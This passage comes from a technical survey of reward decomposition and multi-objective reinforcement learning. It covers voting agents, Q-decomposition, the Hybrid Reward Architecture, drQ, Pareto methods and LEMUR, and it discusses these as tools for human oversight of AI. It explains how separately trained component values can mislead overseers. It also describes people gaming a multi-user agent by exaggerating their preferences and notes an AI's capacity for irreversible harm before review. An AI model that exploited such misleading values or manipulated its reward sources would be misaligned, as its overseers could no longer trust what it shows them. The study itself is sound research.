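It doesn't hold in general, because a Nash equilibrium rules out gains only while the other votes stay fixed, and a false preference changes those votes too. Suppose Ana wants films in the evenings and doesn't care about mornings, while Ben wants sport at both times and cares about them equally. If Ana is honest, she spends all her effort on evenings. Ben needs almost no effort to win the uncontested mornings, so he spends nearly all of his on evenings too, and each gets about half the evenings.

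Now suppose Ana uses her dial to make the agent believe that she also wants films in the morning and that mornings make up a tenth of what matters to her. Solving Shelton's equations for these preferences gives:

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's effort | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Ben's effort | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Share of films | 30% | 57% |

Ben now has to put effort into defending his mornings, so he has less left for the evenings. Ana gets films on 57% of evenings instead of 50%. She loses most of the mornings, but she never cared about them.

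A simpler trick is also possible, since someone who managed to register as two sources would get two units of effort. If Ben noticed what Ana was doing, he could start exaggerating too. The agent fits one fixed set of preferences to all the rewards a person has ever given, so it would mix Ben's honest rewards with his exaggerated ones and might represent neither correctly.

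## Q-decomposition and the Hybrid Reward Architecture

Shelton's agent used votes because rewards from different people have no common scale. If one designer sets all the reward components, the agent can simply add up the component values, but the designer must still decide how to compute them. Each value can assume that the agent will afterwards do whatever is best for that component, or it can be based on the actions the agent will really take. The two choices can lead to very different behaviour.

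### One learner per component

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built one agent out of several subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and does its own reinforcement learning. At every step, each subagent sends its Q-values for all actions to a central arbitrator, which adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

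Russell and Zimdars preferred this to designs in which the subagents only recommend actions. Suppose the hospital robot has three routes, worth 10, 0 and 8 for delivery and 0, 10 and 8 for approval. The delivery subagent recommends the first route and the approval subagent the second. Neither recommends the third, although its values add up to 16 and those of each other route add up to 10. An arbitrator that receives all the Q-values can add them up and choose the third route.

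Splitting the agent can also make learning easier, because a subagent may need only part of the state. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. If one subagent looks for food and another avoids the wolf, each needs to track only the rabbit and one other object, which leaves it 25² = 625 states to learn about.

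### Why separate Q-learners may wait for ever

Russell and Zimdars found that the obvious way to train the subagents, letting each one use Q-learning on its own reward, leads to behaviour that is not the best for the agent as a whole. A very small example shows how bad the result can be.

Suppose an agent has three actions. "Left" gives component 1 a reward of 10, "Right" gives component 2 a reward of 10, and both end the episode. "Wait" gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor is 0.9, and both components have a weight of 1. The agent does best by going left or right immediately, for a return of 10.

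A Q-learner for component 1 learns that left is worth 10 and right is worth 0. It values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because Q-learning's target uses the best next action, which for component 1 is left. The learner for component 2 likewise values waiting at 9, but with right as the next action.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, valued by separate Q-learners | 9 | 9 | 18 |
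| Wait, if the agent goes left next | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The agent waits because 18 is more than 10. At the next step the values are the same, so it waits again and never collects anything. To get the 18 points, it would have to go left and right at the same time. If both values assume the same next action, waiting is worth 9, so the agent acts at once.

More training doesn't help, because each Q-learner is correct about its own component. The error comes from adding the values up. The separate targets add up to

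r + γ Σᵢ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

whereas a single Q-learner for the total reward would use

r + γ maxₐ′ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The first formula uses the best action for each component separately, while the second uses one action for all of them. The first value is therefore never smaller, and it is larger exactly when no single action is best for every component, so separate Q-learners overrate those situations.

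*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) works out when this traps the agent. It calls a state an attractor if an agent that adds up separate Q-values would stay there rather than take any other action. If going left gives a reward of r₁ and going right gives r₂, waiting is worth γ(r₁ + r₂), where γ is the discount factor, and the agent waits if this is more than the larger reward. With equal rewards, the agent waits whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. With rewards of 10 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 10.8, so the agent waits. With rewards of 10 and 1, waiting is worth 9.9, so the agent goes left.

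Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the agent's problem isn't a tie, as the case of 10 and 2 shows, so breaking ties at random wouldn't solve it.

Attractors also occur where no action is labelled "wait". Suppose an agent on a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Stepping towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one point per fruit, the separate values for a step north add up to 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is, and the values for that action add up to 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

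Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot arise if every action is at least as good for each component as losing a turn. They mention resource scheduling, where work on one job need not set back another. Navigation tasks rarely meet this condition, since most steps towards one place lead away from another.

### Learning from the action the agent takes

Russell and Zimdars solved this by training the subagents with Sarsa, so that they all learn from the next action the arbitrator chooses. With lookup tables that cover the full state, the subagents' updates then add up to the ordinary Sarsa update for the total reward, as the first section showed. A single Sarsa learner reaches the best policy for the total reward if it explores enough and gradually stops exploring. The subagents together do the same, so Russell and Zimdars could claim a globally optimal policy for this version.

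They illustrated their results in two domains that require coordination, which Laroche and colleagues list as racing and scheduling. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses their reward in a fishery problem where several fishermen each fish in their own region. Every season, a commissioner decides what share of the local fish each may catch. If every fisherman follows a selfish strategy, the stocks collapse. A separate Q-learner for one fisherman would value this season's quotas as if the commissioner would set all later quotas to suit that fisherman, whereas a Sarsa learner would use the quotas the commissioner actually sets.

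Sprague and Ballard published a method called GM-Sarsa in the same year. GM stands for "greatest mass", meaning the largest sum of Q-values. They argued that policies optimised separately may work badly when merged, and looked for policies that work well in the context of the whole task. Simpkins and Isbell describe the two methods as equivalent.

The guarantee weakens when a subagent observes only part of the state. In the rabbit's world, the food subagent doesn't observe the wolf's position, so it can't predict when the rabbit will run away from food it was about to eat. Laroche and colleagues criticise Sprague and Ballard for not addressing this problem, which may prevent the values from converging. So designers have to balance the efficiency of small subagents against the accuracy of their predictions.

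Adding up Q-values also brings back the problem of scale. Simpkins and Isbell trained a rabbit with GM-Sarsa, then multiplied the reward for avoiding the wolf by ten, as might happen if another programmer had written that part. The rabbit then scored lower on a separate count of meals and encounters with the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell proposed replacing the sum with Arbi-Q, an arbitrator that has its own reward and learns which subagent to obey in each state. Arbi-Q did as well after the change as before it. But someone has to write the extra reward function, and the arbitrator's Q-values rate subagents instead of actions. An observer could use them to see which subagent is worth obeying, but not what each goal gains or loses.

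### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2017) deliberately used separate Q-learning, despite its known flaw, to make learning faster. The paper points out that an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, and that very different value functions can give the same ranking. If the true value function is too complicated to learn, a wrong one that is easy to learn may produce better behaviour.

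The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a network with several groups of outputs, called heads. Each head gives the Q-values of all actions for one reward component, and a final layer adds them up with fixed weights. In the basic version, each head learns by Q-learning on its own component, and its target uses the next action with the highest Q-value in that head. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that the sum is generally not the true value function and that acting on it may not be optimal. However, each head's values are easier to learn, because its component usually depends on only a few features of the state.

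They described a second version, in which each head predicts its component's future total if the agent acted at random from then on. All the heads then evaluate the same policy, so their values add up exactly to that policy's value for the total reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum. This tends to move it towards nearby fruit, because an agent moving at random is more likely to reach a fruit soon if it starts close to it.

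Van Seijen and colleagues first tried both versions on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. HRA, with one head per location, learned clearly better than DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, although both used the same network. The random-policy version of HRA did best. When they gave each head only the agent's position and the state of its own location, HRA improved further, while DQN got worse with the same restricted network.

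Their main test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. They gave every pellet, fruit and ghost a reward component of its own. These are the scores after training:

| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best program published before | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given the objects' positions | 2,423 | 589 |

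A fixed start begins every game the same way, while a random start begins from a moment in a human player's game. A3C is a standard deep learning method that the group trained for comparison. HRA reached its scores after about 150 million frames of play, while A3C was trained on 800 million.

HRA did so well largely because it replaced one huge problem with many small ones. The objects' positions allow about 10⁷⁷ different states. HRA instead learned close to 1,800 predictors, one for each location on each map. Each handled only about a thousand states, so it could be a lookup table rather than a neural network. The predictors were also reusable. To value a pellet, the agent multiplied the output of the predictor for that location by the pellet's points. When a ghost moved, the agent switched to the predictor for its new location without relearning anything.

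Knowing where the objects were can't explain the result, since A3C scored about the same with that information as with raw pixels. But HRA also had a separate reward for every object and predictors built around the maze, so the comparison measures the effect of this human knowledge together with the effect of splitting the reward. The paper's most striking figure, the maximum possible score of 999,990, is even weaker evidence for the split. To reach it, the group added a head that memorised every sequence of moves that had completed a level without losing a life, and replayed it when the same level came up again.

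The Ms. Pac-Man result is not a success for separate Q-learning either. According to the paper's appendix, the heads of the agent that beat human players all estimated values for random movement. They therefore evaluated the same policy, though not the one the agent followed.

Van Seijen and colleagues also had trouble with the weights. With the plain sum, the score rose to about 10,000 and then fell. When only a few pellets were left, few heads still predicted points, and the penalties for ghosts outweighed those points, so the agent had difficulty finishing levels. They solved this by rescaling the sum of the point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1 and reducing the multiplier for ghosts from −1,000 to −10. If a designer gives every object its own component, a category's influence depends on how many of its objects are present as well as on their weights.

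### Three assumptions about the next action

Laroche and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on HRA, compared three kinds of component value in a simpler maze game, Pac-Boy. An egocentric value is calculated as if the agent will next take the best action for that component, as in separate Q-learning. An agnostic value is calculated as if the agent will act randomly, and an empathic value as if it will choose the action with the highest summed value, as it would in practice. They took the names from ways people give advice: as if they were in charge, without assuming anything about what comes next, or with the other person's likely choices in mind.

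Pac-Boy moves around a maze with 75 places for fruit, each with a 50% chance of containing one. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and touching either of two ghosts loses 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It did barely better than a simple linear learner. The agnostic agent did better but rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent was nearly optimal, although it had some difficulty with the last fruits.

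The egocentric agent also became nearly optimal when Laroche and colleagues lowered its discount factor to 0.4, and it learned slightly faster than the empathic one. At that factor, delay reduces the value of a reward so much that waiting is no longer attractive. In the example with three fruits, a step north is now worth 0.53 and walking into the wall only 0.48. But a fruit ten steps away is worth only 0.0001 points, compared with 0.35 at a factor of 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent could no longer detect distant fruit. The empathic agent did better even when its noise had a hundred times the variance.

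Laroche and colleagues note that the agnostic agent would avoid crossing a bridge, because an agent that moved at random would probably fall off. Its component values would be misleading to an observer for the same reason. They would show a large expected loss from falling, even though the agent picks its steps deliberately and might cross safely every time. So component values can be misleading even when they all assume the same policy, if the agent follows a different one.

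### The drQ update

Van Seijen's group wanted high scores and could accept wrong component values. Juozapaitis and her colleagues needed correct ones because they wanted to show them to people as explanations of an agent's choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) sets out three training methods that differ only in the next action used in the target. The Sarsa version is drSARSA, where "dr" stands for decomposed reward. Their preferred method, drQ, uses the action with the highest sum of component values, written a⁺ here. They adapted it from an earlier method for teams of agents.

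The last column below gives the values of waiting in the earlier example, first for component 1 and then for component 2. These values hold if the agent goes left when left and right are tied, and if the drSARSA agent takes a random action a tenth of the time.

| Method | Target for component i | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| drSARSA | rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next | 8.66 + 0.31 = 8.97 |
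| drQ | rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ has the highest sum in s′ | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The drSARSA values are correct for an agent that keeps exploring. They include a small amount for component 2, because a random action will sometimes take the agent right. But designers usually switch exploration off after training, and this agent would then always go left, so the 0.31 would reflect random moves it no longer makes. Reducing exploration during training isn't a complete solution, because an explanation compares the chosen action with the rejected ones, and the agent has to try those inferior actions to learn what they are worth.

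With drQ, the agent can explore freely while it learns the values of the policy it would follow without exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues state a theorem that the sum of the components converges to the optimal Q-values and that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

The first part follows from adding up the targets:

Σᵢ [rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)] = r + γQ(s′, a⁺) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

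The last step holds because a⁺ is by definition the action with the highest total. The result is the ordinary Q-learning target, so the total changes exactly as it would in an agent with a single reward. Laroche and colleagues had shown the same thing in the first version of their paper. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its step size must shrink at a suitable rate.

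The second part is harder because standard proofs rely on each update pulling the estimates towards a fixed point, and drQ lacks this property early in learning. A small change in one component can change which action has the highest sum, and this shifts the targets of all the components. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that the property holds after a finite number of updates. Roughly speaking, the totals are by then accurate enough to identify the best action in each state, so a⁺ stops changing and each component only has to learn the value of a fixed policy.

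The theorem covers lookup tables. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues combined drQ with a neural network but offered no guarantee. Exact ties are a problem even in a table. If the agent in the waiting example chose right instead of left, the two values of waiting would be 0 and 9 instead of 9 and 0, while the total stayed the same. When two options are almost equally good overall, a tiny change in their totals can reverse the reasons an observer reads from the separate values.

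### Stuck beside the treasure

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three methods in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasures. Gold is worth 10 points, and the better treasure is worth 15. The episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, falls off a cliff or meets the monster. Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the correct component values and check what each agent had learned against them.

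The agents trained with drQ and drSARSA found the best route, which goes around the cliffs to the better treasure. Their component values ended up very close to the correct ones, so exploration did little harm to drSARSA here. The HRA agent's values stayed far from correct for its own policy. It reached the square directly below the treasure, where it only had to go up, but it went right, hit the edge of the grid and stayed on the same square until the episode ended.

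The component values showed why. All the methods gave similar predictions for the treasure, but HRA also predicted gold for every action except going up. Its gold head had learned that the agent could still go back for the gold among the cliffs after bumping into the edge, whereas going up would end the episode. The treasure head's predictions for the other actions assumed that the agent would go up on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that delay reduced the treasure's 15 points by only 0.15, so even a small prediction of gold was enough to make the agent stay. The same thing happens in the waiting example, but here the agent learned its values from experience.

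HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where the other two methods learned to land safely. Its lander flew out of the frame or toppled over. Shortly before one crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the component values showed that it was avoiding penalties such as the one for using fuel. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the failure to training the heads separately. They also warn that, in general, HRA's policy can be arbitrarily bad even with unlimited training.

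### Reading the values and changing the weights

The component values in these experiments can be interpreted correctly only if all of them are computed for the policy the agent follows. An observer who saw values of 9 and 9 for waiting would conclude that the agent was about to satisfy both goals, when it would satisfy neither. In CliffWorld, the observer would think the agent was staying put to get gold. That explains its choice, and the researchers used it to find the fault, but staying would not bring gold. Someone overseeing an AI system needs to know both why it chose an action and what the action would lead to. Byrnes's proposal avoids these misleading values because its component values all belong to one policy. A developer who gave each output an ordinary Q-learning target would reintroduce them, even though the network and the sum would look the same.

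Separate Q-learners learn values that don't depend on the weights, so each learner's values remain correct for its own component when a designer changes the weights. This is an apparent advantage for control, but the sum still overrates situations in which the components disagree, which makes the agent hard to steer. Suppose the designer of the waiting agent wants it to go left and lowers the weight on component 2 to w. Waiting is then worth 9 + 9w and left is worth 10, so the agent keeps waiting until w falls below one ninth. With drQ, any weight below 1 makes the agent prefer left.

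The values learned with drQ accurately reflect the agent's reasons, and researchers have used them to build explanations for users. Like the hospital robot's values, though, they can become outdated when the weights change, unless the agent uses a method designed for changing goals without retraining.

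## Multi-objective methods that learn a policy for each set of weights

An agent trained with drQ learns the best policy for one set of weights, and its component values describe that policy. If the weights change, another policy may be best, and the component values may not describe it. Multi-objective reinforcement learning methods learn policies for many trade-offs in advance, so that people can choose among them later. Researchers who work on these methods call the reward components "objectives".

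Vamplew and colleagues explain that an agent needs only one policy if the designer knows the scalarization beforehand and never changes it. If the scalarization is unknown, likely to change or hard to write down, the agent can learn a set of policies, and people can switch between them without retraining the agent. They also describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that watches how a user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of what the user wants and selects another policy from its set.

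### Which policies are worth keeping

Suppose the hospital robot serves two wards, and its return lists the deliveries each ward receives in a day. If the robot stays near ward A all day, the return is (10, 0). If it stays near ward B, the return is (0, 10). If it goes back and forth, it spends much of the day crossing the building, so the return is (4, 4).

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the returns of all policies that no other policy dominates. All three of the robot's policies are on the front. A policy with a return of (3, 4) would not be on the front, because the policy of going back and forth dominates it.

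The convex hull is a smaller set, containing only the policies that have the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. With a weight of w on ward A and 1 − w on ward B, the three policies are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so a designer who can adjust only the weights can never get the robot to follow the third policy, the compromise. That policy is best if policies are judged by their minimum instead, because it gives each ward 4 deliveries and the others leave one ward with none.

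### Convex hull value iteration

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) introduced an algorithm that finds every policy on the convex hull at once. The algorithm builds on value iteration, a standard method for an agent that has a model of its environment. Value iteration repeatedly recalculates the value of each action from the values in the next state until the values stop changing.

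Their version stores a set of vectors for each state and action instead of one number. Each vector contains the component values of one policy that the agent could follow after the action. To update a set, the algorithm:

1. pools the vectors of all actions in the next state
2. discards every vector that is not the best for any weights
3. multiplies the remaining vectors by the discount factor and adds the action's reward vector.

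If chance affects the next state, the algorithm also averages over the possible next states.

We can try this on the waiting example from the previous section, where going left earns (10, 0), going right earns (0, 10), waiting earns nothing and the discount factor is 0.9. Each set starts with only the vector (0, 0). After the first round, the sets for left and right contain (10, 0) and (0, 10) respectively. In the second round, the algorithm pools these with waiting's (0, 0), discards (0, 0), and discounts the remaining two vectors, so waiting's set becomes (9, 0) and (0, 9). Later rounds leave all the sets unchanged.

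Each vector here gives the values of a single policy that the agent can follow, so waiting never gets the misleading values of (9, 9) that separate Q-learners gave it. For any positive weights, waiting is worth nine tenths as much as the better of the other two actions, so the agent takes that better action immediately.

When the designer changes the weights, the agent recalculates the weighted sums and takes the action whose set contains the highest one. Barrett and Narayanan illustrate this with a guinea pig that can reach one of four stashes of food in a maze, where the weights on hay and carrot add up to 1.

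| Location | Hay | Carrot | Best if the weight on hay is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | below 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | never |

Location 4 is on the Pareto front, since no other location offers at least as much of both foods, but it is not on the convex hull. The table also shows that the animal's choice changes in jumps as the weights change. Lowering the weight on hay from 0.95 to 0.65 has no effect, while lowering it from 0.61 to 0.59 makes the animal choose a different location.

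An observer can also use the table to infer a guinea pig's weights from its choice. If it runs to location 3, its weight on hay must be between 0.4 and 0.6. Barrett and Narayanan suggest inferring an agent's weights by collecting its choices and keeping only the weights that fit all of them. Overseers might use this method to check which weights an AI is acting on, but it assumes that the AI acts optimally and that the overseers know all its reward components.

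The main drawback is the amount of computation. With n vectors in each set and d reward components, a simple version of the algorithm can multiply the work of ordinary reinforcement learning by about n^d when d is even. For sets of ten vectors, that is up to 10,000 times the work with four components and up to ten billion times with ten. Barrett and Narayanan expected five or fewer components to be manageable. They tested the algorithm on a small game with three components, in which an agent gathers two resources and may be attacked on the way, and found six optimal policies.

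### Pareto Q-learning

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) presents an algorithm that can find the whole Pareto front, including compromises like the robot's (4, 4). The algorithm learns from experience without needing a model of the environment.

Learning sets from experience raises a problem that ordinary Q-learning doesn't have. Q-learning moves one old estimate towards one target. If an action has three old vectors and the next state offers five new ones, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one, and the sets keep changing as the agent discovers better policies. Van Moffaert and Nowé solved this by storing an action's immediate reward separately from what can follow it. After each action, the agent:

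1. updates its average of the reward vectors that the action has brought
2. pools the vectors of all actions in the next state
3. removes the dominated ones and stores the rest as the action's possible futures.

Whenever the agent needs the action's full values, it multiplies each stored future by the discount factor and adds the average reward.

After training, the user picks a return from the list for the starting state, and the agent has to follow the policy that produces it. In an undiscounted example from the paper, the first action earns (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three actions, worth (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). The user can choose between totals of (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). If the user picks (2.2, 0.4), the agent takes the first action, subtracts the (0.2, 0) it has earned and looks for an action worth (2.0, 0.4). If it didn't keep track of the remaining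 return, it might switch trade-offs between steps and end up with a return that another policy dominates.

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure on a small grid with ten treasures, the more valuable ones further away. The objectives are to find a valuable treasure and to keep the trip short, and each treasure corresponds to one policy on the Pareto front. They first trained agents on weighted sums of the objectives, using ten evenly spaced sets of weights. These agents learned only two of the ten policies, one that fetches a treasure worth 1 in a single step and one that fetches a treasure worth 124 in 19 steps. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, but its best version found all ten policies.

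A user of this algorithm can see what each policy would achieve on every objective before choosing a policy. But Van Moffaert and Nowé gave no formal proof that the values converge, and their algorithm works only for tasks that end. It also relies on lookup tables, so it can't handle camera images.

### When the average hides a loss

Suppose the hospital robot tosses a coin every morning and spends the day near ward A or ward B. On average, each ward gets 5 deliveries a day, which is more than the 4 it gets when the robot goes back and forth. Yet every day one ward gets nothing. If the hospital judges policies by their worst-served ward, its verdict depends on whether it takes the average or the minimum first:

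| | Average deliveries | Minimum of the averages | Average of the daily minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Back and forth | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The first criterion is the utility of the expected returns, and the second is the expected utility of the returns. They always agree for a weighted sum. With weights of one half, for example, the coin toss is worth 5 under both. They can disagree for non-linear rules such as the minimum.

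The right criterion depends on the situation. Averages may matter most if the wards can store supplies for a week, but the hospital should look at each day separately if patients need medicine every day. Van Moffaert and Nowé mention a similar problem in medicine, where one treatment works well but has severe side effects and another is mild but less effective. Choosing between them at random could look good on average and still be unacceptable for each patient.

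This affects Byrnes's suggestion that an AGI could act on the minimum of its component values. Component values are expected totals, so his rule uses the first criterion. An agent following it would prefer an action that leads to the coin toss, with component values of (5, 5), to a certain (4, 4), even though the coin toss always leaves one component with nothing. An agent that applied the second criterion would have to predict both the average returns and how the returns vary together.

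Non-linear rules also make learning harder. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the rule must apply to the whole return, not to the reward at each step. If the robot earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1), the minimum of the total is 1, but the minimums of the two steps add up to 0. The best action can also depend on the rewards already earned. If the robot has made three deliveries to ward A, it should go to ward B next, but if it is in the same place and has made three to ward B, it should go to ward A. An agent that doesn't keep track of its earlier rewards can't tell these situations apart.

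### One network for all weights

For larger problems, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a neural network that takes the weights as an extra input. Given a state and a set of weights w, it outputs the component values of each action under the policy that it has learned for those weights. The target is:

target = r + γQ(s′, a⁺; w)

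Here r is the reward vector and a⁺ is the action with the highest weighted sum in the next state under w. This is the drQ target, except that the network can be used with many weights.

A network that trained only on the current weights might forget the policies it had learned for earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore trained it on each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those used earlier. They also gave the agent a second memory for past episodes with a wide variety of returns. Without it, most of the stored experience would come from the latest weights and might be little use for other weights.

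They tested the network on Minecart, a simulation they designed in which an agent steers a cart using only images. The cart collects two kinds of ore from five mines and sells them at its base. The objectives are the amount sold of each ore and the fuel used, and the weights represent prices. The standard version has seven ranges of prices, each with a different best policy. For example, when fuel is very expensive, the best policy is to collect nothing.

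The results below show regret averaged over training, where regret is the difference between the best possible weighted return and the one the agent achieved. All the agents had the second memory.

| | Prices change abruptly every 50,000 steps | Prices shift gradually all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as input, component values as output | 0.180 | 0.219 |
| A separate network for each policy | 0.191 | 0.746 |
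| One network trained on the current weights only | 0.285 | 0.430 |
| Weights as input, only the total value as output | 0.308 | 0.430 |

The separate networks did almost as well when they had time to learn, but failed when prices kept changing. Unlike the agent in the first row, the agent in the last row did not output component values and trained only on randomly chosen past weights. When Abels and colleagues trained a network on weights chosen this way but let it output component values, its regret was 0.220 and 0.287. This supports Byrnes's guess that separate outputs could make an agent's predictions more accurate.

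*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that shares more information between weights. Its update target uses the best solution found under any weights. Suppose the network's policy for equal weights would earn (3, 3), while its policy for other weights would earn (5, 4). The second policy is also better for equal weights, so the update uses it for both. An agent that learned about each set of weights separately might take much longer to find it.

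When people change the weights, a network of this kind can immediately switch to a new policy and show component values for it. That removes the problem of outdated values if the network is accurate for the new weights. If the hospital robot has always trained with a substantial weight on approval, its predictions for a weight of zero are extrapolations and may be wrong.

### Learning the objectives from people's preferences

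These methods need a formula for each reward, which designers may be unable to write. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rewards from several human teachers. Each teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher and uses the models' scores as the components of a vector reward.

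LEMUR then trains several policies, each with different weights on the teachers. The policies share their experience, and the system recalculates all the stored rewards whenever a reward model changes. Training a policy for each set of weights is called decomposition, and it splits a multi-objective problem into many problems with a single reward. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) provides a general framework for it, and Ropke (2026) shows how decomposition can extend established single-reward methods to learning the Pareto front.

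Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a lunar lander, two simulated running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Two programs acted as teachers with conflicting aims, such as speed and saving energy. LEMUR's scores on both teachers' true rewards were closer than any competing method's to those of an agent that could observe the rewards. Agents that averaged the teachers' rewards, or trained one reward model on both teachers' answers, made little progress.

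The scoring favoured LEMUR over these agents because it used whichever of LEMUR's six policies suited each teacher best, while an agent with one policy had to satisfy both teachers with it. PbMORL, an earlier method that also had six policies, is a fairer comparison. LEMUR covered a clearly larger range of good trade-offs than PbMORL for one of the running robots, but the differences in the other three tasks were within the normal variation between runs.

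LEMUR also worked with three and four simulated teachers. In the only test with people, two of the researchers acted as teachers and each compared 200 pairs of clips, which took less than half an hour. They reported that one of the policies balanced the two preferences they had been instructed to express, fast running and calm, low-effort movement. This shows that the method can work with human answers, but it doesn't show how well it would work with people who don't know the system or who disagree about something more serious.

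Someone inspecting an agent's values also learns less when the components are teachers rather than named goals. They can see that an option would please teacher A, but not what teacher A likes about it. Shelton's problem of scale remains too. Comparing clips doesn't reveal how much one person's preferences should count against another's, so someone still has to choose the weights on the teachers.

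### Policies with similar scores can behave differently

Users who choose a policy by its returns may also miss important differences in behaviour. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* with a version of Deep Sea Treasure that has treasures on both sides of the submarine. Two policies can have almost the same treasure value and travel time even though one goes left and the other goes right. If the water on one side belongs to a hostile country, this difference matters a great deal, but neither objective includes it.

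To find such pairs, they record 50 runs of each policy and use a neural network to summarise the states and actions as a short list of numbers. They then look for policies with similar returns but very different summaries. Two measures capture how well similarity in returns matches similarity in behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.51 and 0.47 in the left-right version, compared with 0.99 and 1.00 in a version where the treasures lie along a smooth curve.

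A good overall match can still have exceptions. Among 160 policies for a simulated one-legged robot, both measures were about 0.95. But the method picked out two with similar returns, and in videos one lunged forward with large movements while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. For a two-legged robot, the differences it picked out were hard to see. Mone and colleagues say their method can't determine whether a difference matters, so people still have to inspect the policies it flags.

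These results show that adjusting weights can be risky, because a small change may move an agent to a policy with almost the same component values but very different behaviour. The user wouldn't notice this from the values, which measure only what the designers chose to reward.

### More control for more training

In these methods, changing the weights can replace the agent's whole policy, which Byrnes's design is not meant to do. For example, the research assistant never proposed the slow experiments under its old policy, but it could propose them immediately under a policy learned for zero weight on praise. It might also drop habits it had formed to win praise, although a network that shares its parameters across all weights could keep some of them.

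These methods need more training, and the amount rises steeply with the number of objectives. Suppose designers want to cover every combination of weights that adds up to 1, in steps of 0.1. With two objectives there are 11 combinations, with four there are 286, and with ten there are 92,378. Many combinations may share a best policy, and a single network doesn't have to store a separate policy for each, but it still has to make good predictions across the whole range. Vamplew and colleagues report that most research uses only two to four objectives, and that an AI based on one well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten. Byrnes imagined a separate component for every command, which would require even more objectives, and each new command would mean training the policies again.

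An agent trained on every trade-off between profit and safety also learns a policy that ignores safety, and anyone who can set the weights can make the agent follow it. Barrett and Narayanan suggest restricting the range of weights to save computation. The same restriction could keep an agent from learning the most dangerous policies, but its overseers would have to choose the range before training.

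The largest limitation is that people can trade off only the rewards they named in advance. No weighting of treasure and time will reliably keep the submarine out of hostile waters. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) propose a way to correct such omissions in an AGI. The system would learn the best policies for all possible utility functions and select one, perhaps with advice from its users. An overseer would then review the outcome and the system's explanation of its choice, and could change the objectives, the utility function or the set of policies. They recommend regular inspections as well as reviews after incidents. But the overseer would have to notice the missing objective, and adding it would require new training or planning. A sufficiently capable system might also cause irreversible harm before the first review.

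## Successor features and other methods for changing goals without retraining

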